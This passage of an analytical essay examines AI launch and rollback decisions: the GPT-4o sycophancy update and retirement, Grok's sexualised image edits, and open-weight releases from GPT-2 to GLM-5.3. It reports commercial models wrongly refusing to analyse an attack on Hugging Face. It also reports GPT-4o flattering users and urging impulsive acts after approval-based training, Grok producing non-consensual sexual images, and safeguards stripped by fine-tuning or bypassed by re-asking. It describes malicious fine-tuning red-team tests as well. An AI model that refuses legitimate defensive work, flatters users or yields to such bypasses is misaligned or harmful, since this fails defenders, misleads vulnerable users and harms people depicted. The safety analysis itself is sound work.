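In the consumer market, however, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by early November 2026, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). The market research company Emarketer forecast that 36.6% of US internet users would use ChatGPT that year, 27.4% would use Gemini and 5.4% would use Claude. An Emarketer analyst quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* said that Claude was "just not competitive" as a consumer product.

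Google has closed much of the gap with ChatGPT but has not regained the lead. In June 2026 ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market fell below half for the first time as more people chose Gemini (Hale (2026), *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). ChatGPT was still growing, but more slowly than OpenAI had planned. In July it was only approaching a billion weekly users, a target OpenAI had meant to reach by the end of 2025 (Hess (2026), *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*). Exact comparisons are difficult because the companies count users differently (International Business Times (2026), *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude*). OpenAI usually publishes weekly figures, while Google's 650 million was monthly.

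A likely explanation is that business customers can switch models more easily. A software company using a model through a programming interface can test several and change to the best one. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, did this in July 2024 when it replaced OpenAI's models with Claude as its default, even though OpenAI had invested in it. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and letters has less reason to run tests, and Goldman notes that for many people ChatGPT is synonymous with AI. Google could counter that habit by putting Gemini in front of the billions of people who already used its products, but Anthropic had no such products.

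Even so, Claude's small share is an imperfect measure of what Anthropic lost by waiting. The company has long concentrated on business customers, and Amodei told Kahn that consumer companies tend to end up selling advertising, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive. He may have come to this view partly because Anthropic had already lost the consumer market, but a company that doesn't try very hard to win consumers will have few of them regardless of what happened in 2022. Anthropic's reputation for caution also helped it with businesses. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed his company towards Anthropic because they considered its model more secure.

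Consumers can also switch chatbots. In 2026, after Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over a contract and OpenAI signed one, Claude rose to first place in downloads on Apple's App Store, according to DT Next's *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal*. But people who download an app may not use it every day, and the dispute brought unusual publicity.

### How far the episode generalises

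Accelerationists can fairly cite the episode as evidence that a company can lose a very large market through a short delay. But it is also evidence against the stronger claim that a lost lead can't be regained, because within about three years both companies had models as good as OpenAI's, and Anthropic went on to earn more than OpenAI.

However, Google and Anthropic were unusually well placed to recover. Google had a huge search business to fund its recovery, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion by 2024, much of it during the investment boom that ChatGPT set off. Inflection AI, which Suleyman co-founded after leaving Google, did less well. It raised $1.5 billion and also released its chatbot after ChatGPT, by which time, Suleyman says, "all bets were off". He left for Microsoft in early 2024.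 Inflection was late for reasons other than caution, but its experience is a reason not to judge the harm of delay only by the companies that survived it.

The size of the loss is uncertain too. Amodei's belief that Anthropic gave up the consumer lead assumes that it would have won that lead by launching first. It might have run short of computing power, or OpenAI might have overtaken it within weeks. Amodei also has some reason to favor this assumption, since a larger sacrifice reflects better on the company.

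A lead lost in the future may be harder to regain than the one at stake in 2022. By late 2025, Claude was drafting about 90% of Anthropic's code, according to Kahn, and the company's product chief, Mike Krieger, hoped for a "flywheel effect" in which models help to write the code for their successors. If that works, a developer a few months ahead could use that time to extend its lead. ChatGPT brought OpenAI users, money and fame but did little to help it build its next model, so rivals with enough money and talent could catch up.

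## GPT-4o and Grok's image editing: launches that were switched off

In 2022 Google and Anthropic held back chatbots that they could have switched off after launch. Three years later, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, let people on the social network X use its chatbot Grok to alter photographs of strangers. Both companies hosted their models, so they could change them after launch. OpenAI restored its previous version within five days, and X restricted Grok in two steps over about two weeks, but neither company could undo what had happened in the meantime.

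### What OpenAI's tests missed

ChatGPT had offered the model GPT-4o since May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in its first year. Engineers update the model by training it further. They have it answer prompts, score the answers with several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct or safe, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

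The April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The new version complimented users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

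Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour, ran safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users, and asked experts to talk to the model. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with everyone else's. The automated tests looked good and the trial users liked the update. No test measured sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some of the experts said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and has since called that the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought its biggest mistake was to trust the test results over the experts.

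Another weakness of the A/B test was that its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then tested it partly by measuring that approval. A larger trial of the same kind would probably have been just as reassuring, because staged release helps little if the developer measures the wrong thing at each stage.

### The rollback

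OpenAI's accounts make it possible to follow the withdrawal almost day by day:

- **24–25 April:** OpenAI gave the update to all users over a Thursday and Friday, without announcing it, because it expected the change to be subtle.
- **27 April:** By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which removed much of the problem.
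- **28 April:** On Monday it began to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.
- **29 April:** Sam Altman announced that free users had the old version back and that paying users would have it later that day, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported.

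Most users therefore had the faulty version for about four days. OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The rollback could not take back the advice the model had already given them. Neither of the company's accounts estimates how many people acted on bad advice or mentions any attempt to find them.

OpenAI correctly judged that it could withdraw the update but underestimated how much harm a change of tone could do, partly because it had not realised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The update was a patch under Buhai's distinction between patches and pivots, and it was as easy to reverse as that label implies. Afterwards OpenAI concluded that no launch is small. It promised to block future launches over behavioural faults such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the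 only evidence was testers' impressions.

### Removing a model that people were attached to

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. On Sunday 10 August Altman promised to bring the model back. By Tuesday he had done so, but only for paying customers, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reported. He later admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

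The removal was easy to reverse, and OpenAI reversed it in five days. But withdrawing GPT-4o without hurting anyone had become much harder. In April, users had known the faulty version for less than a week, and few had reason to miss it. By August they had known GPT-4o for fifteen months, and some had come to rely on it for company or emotional support. A developer may be able to switch off a product at any time, but users may lose more the longer they have used it.

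Altman wrote on 11 August that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier technologies. In the same statement, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI changing ChatGPT 5 after user backlash*, he said that a small percentage of users could not tell role-play from reality, and that OpenAI did not want its models to reinforce delusions. OpenAI therefore risked harming some users by keeping GPT-4o and harming others, or even the same users, by removing it.

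OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o was more gradual. On 29 January 2026, it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). Business and education customers could keep it in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could keep using it through the API.

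*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated that the 0.1% was still about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The percentage may understate how many people wanted the model, since users who did not pay had been unable to choose it since August. Some users protested again, and others tried to make their own versions using the programming interface, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that healthy people might be fine without GPT-4o but that others could grieve as they would for a friend.

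### The lawsuits

On 6 November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them. The Japanese website 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's Remember Who Did What"), which summarises the Associated Press's report, lists the cases as ongoing.

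In a later suit, a disabled man with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). In October 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The same month, eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and that the company misled their parents.

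These are allegations, and it is hard to prove what part a chatbot played in someone's death. But if the November plaintiffs are right, the April rollback did not solve the problem, because it restored an earlier version of GPT-4o and their complaint is about the model's original release. OpenAI could switch the model off and, if it loses, pay compensation, but neither would undo a death.

### Keeping a retired model's weights

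OpenAI could restore GPT-4o in August only because it still had the weights. A company that retires a model can just stop running it or also delete the weights, and only deletion is irreversible. To offer a model to the public, a company has to set aside expensive computers for it, even if few people use it. Storing the weights costs very little by comparison. If the company deleted them and later changed its mind, it would have to train the model again. Training involves chance as well as large amounts of data and human feedback, so the result would be similar to the old model but not identical.

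In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly so that it could offer them again. This lets the company save most of the cost of running an old model and still bring it back if users turn out to need it or researchers want to study it. OpenAI's retirement notice for GPT-4o contains no such promise, although the company must have kept the weights for as long as it sold access to the model through its API.

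The promise helps users less than it helps the company. It does not oblige Anthropic to reopen access to any model, so someone who depended on one still loses it unless the company decides otherwise. To reproduce the product people remember, engineers would need the old system prompt and the surrounding software as well as the weights.

### Grok's image editing

Grok has an account on X that replies publicly to anyone who writes to it. In late December 2025, users began asking it to edit photographs of real women and children to remove their clothes, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Demand rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. From then until 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions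 of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

The problem was public knowledge within days. On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account about "lapses in safeguards" that needed urgent repair. A chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its developer knew, but press agencies were also covering the story by then. X did not restrict the feature until 8 January, when it limited image creation to users who paid for certain premium features. Conger and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later, X announced that nobody could use Grok's account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothes.

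Grok posted an average of nearly half a million images a day over those nine days, so each day of delay mattered. The second restriction also applied only to Grok's account on X. When Conger and colleagues published their analysis on 22 January, people could still make sexual images privately in Grok's own app and on its website.

### How many images were sexualised

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, each made a separate estimate.

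| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| **Period** | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| **Images posted by Grok** | More than 4.4 million | About 4.6 million |
| **Images examined** | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | A random sample of 20,000 |
| **What it counted** | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| **Result** | At least 41%, or 1.8 million | About 65%, or 3 million |

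The newspaper used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and its reporters checked a selection by hand. CCDH also used AI to help sort images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's figures. Of the 20,000 images in the sample, 12,995 were sexualised, and 101 of those probably showed children. CCDH scaled these counts up to all the images Grok had made and estimated that 3,002,712 were sexualised, of which 23,338 probably showed children.

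Chance could shift the first estimate by only about 1% either way, because the sample is so large. The second estimate depends on just 101 images, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, is therefore wrong to write that Grok made "at least" 23,000 such images, since that number is the middle of the range.

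The definition of "sexualised" affects the estimate more than sampling error does. CCDH included any image of a person in underwear or swimwear, which would presumably cover Musk's bikini picture. It also did not assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. The three million is therefore not a count of victims. But if even one in ten of the images showed a real person who had not consented, that would be 300,000 in eleven days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

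### What the restrictions left in place

On 5 January, one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" beneath a picture that Grok had made of her. X could delete the post, but not any copies that people had already saved or sent elsewhere. When X restricted the feature, it stopped Grok's account from making more such pictures, but the existing ones could still circulate.

Even the shutdown was incomplete. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit AI-made images were still available on Grok's platform. In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*). One reason to seek a court order is that a developer that can restrict a hosted product at any time can also lift the restriction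 later.

### The regulators' response

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations in January. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It asked, among other things, whether X had reassessed the risks before making a significant change to its service. British law requires this reassessment, so a platform must do some checking before launch even if it could easily withdraw the change.

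The investigation has moved much more slowly than the images spread. On 3 February Ofcom decided that its powers did not cover xAI in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. In October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that nine months after opening the case, it had not issued even a provisional finding. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

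The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission wrote in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risks of Grok's image tools "seem to have materialised". An official told reporters that X's fixes had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. In early December Vergnolle still treated the case as a test that the EU had yet to pass, and asked whether Europe needed new rules or better enforcement of the old ones.

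The EU has nevertheless banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban, which is part of the AI Act, has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the text, which covers realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or of that person in "sexually explicit activities". Many of the bikini pictures in CCDH's estimate would probably fall outside that wording. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement may be uneven. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked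 a proper enforcement framework.

### Users and bystanders

GPT-4o's faults mainly harmed its users and, if the plaintiffs are right, their families. Grok's image editing harmed people whose photographs it altered at someone else's request. Some were musicians or actresses and others were ordinary users of X, but a person could appear in an altered photograph without ever having used Grok or even X.

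The difference affected how quickly each company had a reason to act. OpenAI's users were its customers, and the company noticed their complaints within days. After they protested in August, they got their model back. The people whose photographs Grok altered had no comparable influence, while those requesting the edits were getting what they wanted. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, but didn't mention the images. X's first restriction still let paying customers use the tool, and X imposed a broader one only under pressure from regulators. A company that relies on users' reactions to decide when to switch something off may therefore be slow to notice, or care about, harm to anyone else.

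### The case for fixing after launch

People who favour launching early can fairly point out that switching the features off worked. OpenAI ended the flattery in less than a week. If it had published the updated model's weights, people could have kept running that version indefinitely. X was slower, but nine more days at the same rate would have produced another 4.4 million images.

They also argue that some faults appear only when large numbers of people use a product. Suppose that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of every 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing the fault, whereas a million conversations with the public would contain about a hundred examples. No developer can think of everything that hundreds of millions of people will ask, so one that waited until it had found every fault would never launch. OpenAI says that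 real use helps it to find subtle problems, such as changes in tone, that its tests miss. Gans emphasises the same kind of learning through adoption.

The April update is only a partial example. Two days of general use did persuade OpenAI of a problem that its tests had missed, but the flattery was not rare and some of its experts had sensed that something was wrong. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by someone whose team had built tests for AI misbehaviour, argues that OpenAI should certainly have tested for sycophancy, and also asks what such tests would have shown. OpenAI might have launched anyway, but it could have learned much more before involving 500 million people.

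Users' attachment to GPT-4o is a better example of something that only wide use could reveal. A trial lasting a few weeks could hardly have shown how people would feel about losing a model after more than a year. But it is a weak argument for relying on rollback, because by the time OpenAI understood the problem, withdrawing the model hurt the people the company was worried about. Fixing after launch works best for faults that appear quickly, before people depend on the product.

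The argument is weakest for Grok. Apps that undress people in photographs already existed, so xAI had good reason to expect such requests. Public use showed how many people wanted the pictures, but xAI did not need millions of images to find out that Grok would make them. Its staff could have tried a few requests before the launch.

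## Publishing model weights, from GPT-2 to GLM-5.3

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the power that let OpenAI and X restrict what they had launched. Hardly anyone disputes this, so arguments about open weights are mostly about how much harm the model could do and whether those who might cause it could get something similar elsewhere.

### Why a developer cannot recall a model

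Weights are files, and anyone who has downloaded them can post them again, as people did within hours with WizardLM 2. Large models are somewhat harder to use. The Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for running its model Kimi K3, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic model of open releases. Few people own that many, but a criminal group could rent them. Developers also often publish smaller versions of their models. DeepSeek released six alongside R1 in January 2025.

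People who download a model can also remove its safeguards. Some safeguards are separate from the model, such as programs that screen requests and staff who ban abusive users, and anyone running their own copy can leave these out. The developer also trains the model itself to refuse harmful requests. But that training only adjusts the weights, and anyone who has them can adjust them again by training the model on examples of compliance. In 2023 Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 without damaging its general abilities.

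Sometimes even that is unnecessary. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested leading open models in July 2026. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and that testers got past this by asking again a few times. Researchers are looking for sturdier safeguards, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, but a recent preprint found that no current method withstands every kind of tampering, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026).

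Later corrections reach only people who choose to install them, and governments have little more power over copies than developers do. Commey observes that American chip export controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. China's rules for public AI services do not apply to copies held abroad.

Some users want a model that nobody can withdraw. According to AISI, one benefit of open weights is that providers cannot change or retire a model people have come to depend on. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the people who protested in February 2026 could have kept using it.

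### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote paragraphs of fairly coherent text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI published only the smallest version, which had 124 million, because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing.

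OpenAI then released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. Staged release does not normally suit open weights, but OpenAI partly got around this by releasing the smaller models first. It could not take back a version once it was out, but each was weaker than the next, so the company could look for misuse of a small model before deciding about a larger one.

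OpenAI described what it had learned in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) and in a statement that accompanied the full model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised the largest model's output about 95% of the time, which the company did not consider good enough to use alone. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

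That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI could not see what people did with downloaded copies and acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. But if people had used GPT-2 to spread convincing propaganda on a large scale, somebody would probably have noticed.

Many researchers had thought the precautions excessive from the start. Anima Anandkumar, who worked at Nvidia and Caltech, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its results impossible to reproduce. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, jokingly asked whether people should stop having babies, since every new human could also generate fake news. Some critics suspected a publicity stunt, since newspapers around the world reported that OpenAI had built a text generator too dangerous to release.

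Withholding the model also kept its capability out of public hands for less time than the release dates suggest. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young computer scientists from Brown University, published their own copy of the largest GPT-2, trained using about $50,000 of computing. They reasoned that anyone with money and bad intentions could do the same. OpenAI had said in February that other researchers would be able to reproduce its work, so it never expected to keep the capability to itself for long.

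OpenAI was right that it could not take the weights back, but it overestimated the harm from releasing them. In terms of the earlier worked example, GPT-2 turned out to be a product worth launching even if nobody could ever withdraw it. OpenAI could not be sure of this in February, when nobody had seen what people would do with such a model. Waiting gave it time to find out, and the main drawback was that outside researchers went nine months without access to the largest version.

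The critics have a stronger argument about the decision's later effects. People who doubt a new warning about AI still bring up GPT-2, so a false alarm can make later, better-founded ones harder to believe. OpenAI's defenders reply that the company called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and wanted the field to practise such decisions before the stakes rose.

### Testing the worst case before publishing gpt-oss

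OpenAI did not publish another language model's weights until 5 August 2025, when it released gpt-oss in two sizes. The smaller runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, and the larger runs on a single high-end chip. In July, Sam Altman had postponed the release to allow more safety tests, explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

Testing the model exactly as OpenAI meant to publish it would have revealed little, because an attacker could retrain it the next day. So OpenAI's researchers tried to do what an attacker would do, and to do it better. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests. They then made separate attempts to raise its abilities as far as they could in two fields:

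- **Biology:** They gave the model a web browser and rewarded it for succeeding at tasks related to creating biological threats.
- **Cybersecurity:** They rewarded it for solving "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text.

They compared the retrained gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3 and with open models that people could already download, from companies including DeepSeek and Moonshot. OpenAI had rated o3, a hosted model, below "High" on its scale of dangerous capabilities. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both fields. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the other open models came close to the retrained gpt-oss without any special training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly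 increase the biological capabilities available in open models but would not advance them much.

The o3 comparison tested whether gpt-oss was dangerous at all, and the other comparison tested whether it would add to the existing danger. GPT-2 shows why the second comparison matters. Once Gokaslan and Cohen had published their copy, OpenAI could prevent very little by withholding the original.

OpenAI's approach suits an irreversible decision well, because the developer looks for the worst outcome while it can still decide not to publish. But exercises and question sets are only a rough guide to whether a real person could carry out an attack, and OpenAI tested only two fields. The results also date from the summer of 2025, and someone may find a better way to retrain gpt-oss in 2028.

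Measuring a release against what is already public can also let risk build up gradually, as Bengio and colleagues describe, because each new open model becomes part of the comparison for the next. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with o3, which gave it some protection because that standard did not change when another company published a stronger model.

### GLM-5.3

The next year, on 14 August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, a model that was much better at hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected partners would try the model first. The journalists Baptista and Chen quoted an observer who believed that no Chinese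 developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights before.

Z.ai argued that the model would help defenders find and repair weaknesses sooner, but acknowledged that attackers could use it too. The company planned to offer the most sensitive functions only to verified users. It could enforce this rule on its own service but not on a downloaded copy, whose owner decides which functions to use. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the company published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline.

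In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that the model could build complete cyberattacks without human help. In their simulations, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, but acknowledged that it can also help defenders.

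Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026), a French summary of the findings, adds that a lighter version of the model built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40. It also reports that copies without safeguards were already circulating online.

Anthropic sells hosted models and competes with Z.ai, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger of open models. But others also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model twelve days earlier. The security company Irregular later tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests,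 researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models.

Z.ai also had some warning about safeguards, because in July CAISI had found that those of the previous model, GLM-5.2, allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety checks, so it clearly understood that it could not recall them. If it also believed that eleven days of work would produce safeguards that lasted after publication, it underestimated how irreversible publication was in that narrower respect. It may instead have expected the safeguards to fail and decided that the benefits of publication outweighed the risk.

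### The case for open models

Supporters of open models replied with several arguments, some of which predate GLM-5.3. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wants the United States to publish more open models of its own, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours caution. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for openness is that it keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, argues that activists need such models to fight authoritarian governments. These benefits depend partly on irreversibility, because a government can order a company to switch off a hosted model but cannot have every copy of an open one switched off.

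Defenders of open models also compare them to Linux, whose code anyone can inspect. Thousands of people find and repair its faults, which arguably makes it safer than closed-source software. The analogy works for faults that hurt the user, because the owner of a vulnerable computer has every reason to install a repair. But a criminal running GLM-5.3 has no reason to install better safeguards, so the community's improvements don't reach the people most likely to misuse the model.

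Supporters also say that closed models fail people defending against cyberattacks. When AI agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, commercial models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards wrongly flagged the evidence as a hacking attempt. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open model that it ran itself.

Some doubt that the danger is as great as Anthropic and OpenAI suggest. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this warning with a joint American and British evaluation of Kimi K3. On 41 tasks, that model never ran code of its choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. These results are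 reassuring about Kimi K3 but are poor evidence about GLM-5.3, a later model that did better than any other open model in Irregular's tests.

The last charge is that Anthropic was inconsistent. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, pointed out that Anthropic was the only major AI company not to sign a July letter supporting open weights, although it had made a similar case in June against the forced withdrawal of Fable 5. However, Anthropic could restrict Fable 5 again if the flaw in its safeguards proved worse than it thought, while Z.ai cannot do the same with GLM-5.3. A developer is not being inconsistent if it asks for more evidence of safety before a release that it cannot undo.

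Washington debated banning open models that summer but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla, which favours open models, estimates that they trail closed ones by about four months. AISI estimates that the gap in hacking skills is four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. If these estimates are right, withholding one open model might achieve little, because another would soon take its place. Whether that is a good argument for publishing depends on who would have to wait for the replacement.

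### Who is delayed when a developer withholds a model

Commey tries to answer that question with a mathematical model. He starts from Kapoor and colleagues' argument that people should judge the risk of an open model against its substitutes (other ways to get a similar capability). A foreign intelligence service that wants a hacking model may steal one, build one, buy access through an intermediary or wait for another company to publish. If the service already has a substitute, withholding a model from it achieves nothing. A small hospital's security team may have none of these options, so withholding the model could delay the hospital more than the intelligence service.

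Commey considers three groups: sophisticated adversaries, defenders, and opportunistic attackers who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get. He assumes that each member of the first two groups has a constant chance of finding a substitute at any moment. If λ is the rate at which a group finds substitutes, measured per year, then the average time to find one is 1/λ years, and the probability of having found one after t years is:

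1 − e^(−λt)

If the developer publishes the model, the probability is 1 from the start. The difference is what publication adds to the chance of access:

1 − (1 − e^(−λt)) = e^(−λt)

His baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. These are illustrative assumptions, not measurements, and they give the following results:

| | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders | Casual attackers with no other route |
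|---|---|---|---|
| **Average time to find a substitute** | 1.05 years | 1.43 years | Never |
| **Chance of access after one year without release** | 0.61 | 0.50 | About 0 |
| **What release adds after one year** | 0.39 | 0.50 | About 1 |
| **What release adds after two years** | 0.15 | 0.25 | About 1 |

By these figures, publication increases defenders' access more than that of sophisticated adversaries, most of whom would have had a similar model within a year anyway. But it increases access most for casual attackers, who would otherwise have had none.

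The comparison between the first two groups depends heavily on the assumptions. Commey's baseline also assumes that the model is slightly more useful to an adversary than to a defender, by 1.10 to 0.95. Multiplying the chances of access by those figures gives about 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders after one year, so defenders still gain more. But over less than about seven months, adversaries would gain more, because few people in either group would have found a substitute yet. Adversaries also gain more if defenders are quicker to find substitutes. In one of Commey's examples, publication adds almost four times as much to adversaries' access as to defenders'.

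### When open release does better

More access does not necessarily improve welfare, which also depends on what people do with the model. Commey therefore adds up the benefits and harms of each policy over time, discounting later ones at a rate of 35% a year, so that harm a year away counts about 70% as much as harm today.

Suppose that V is the total discounted harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from the first day. If the developer withholds it, they start later. With a discount rate of ρ, the share of the harm that withholding prevents is:

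ρ / (λ + ρ) = 0.35 / (0.95 + 0.35) ≈ 0.27

The adversaries would still do the other 73%, because they would find substitutes. Now let N be the net value of everything else that publication changes: the gains to defenders and ordinary users, less the harm from casual misuse and any irreversible loss. In the simplest version of Commey's model, publication is better if N is greater than the adversary harm that withholding would have prevented. Rearranging this gives the threshold for adversaries' rate of finding substitutes:

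λ* = ρ(V/N − 1)

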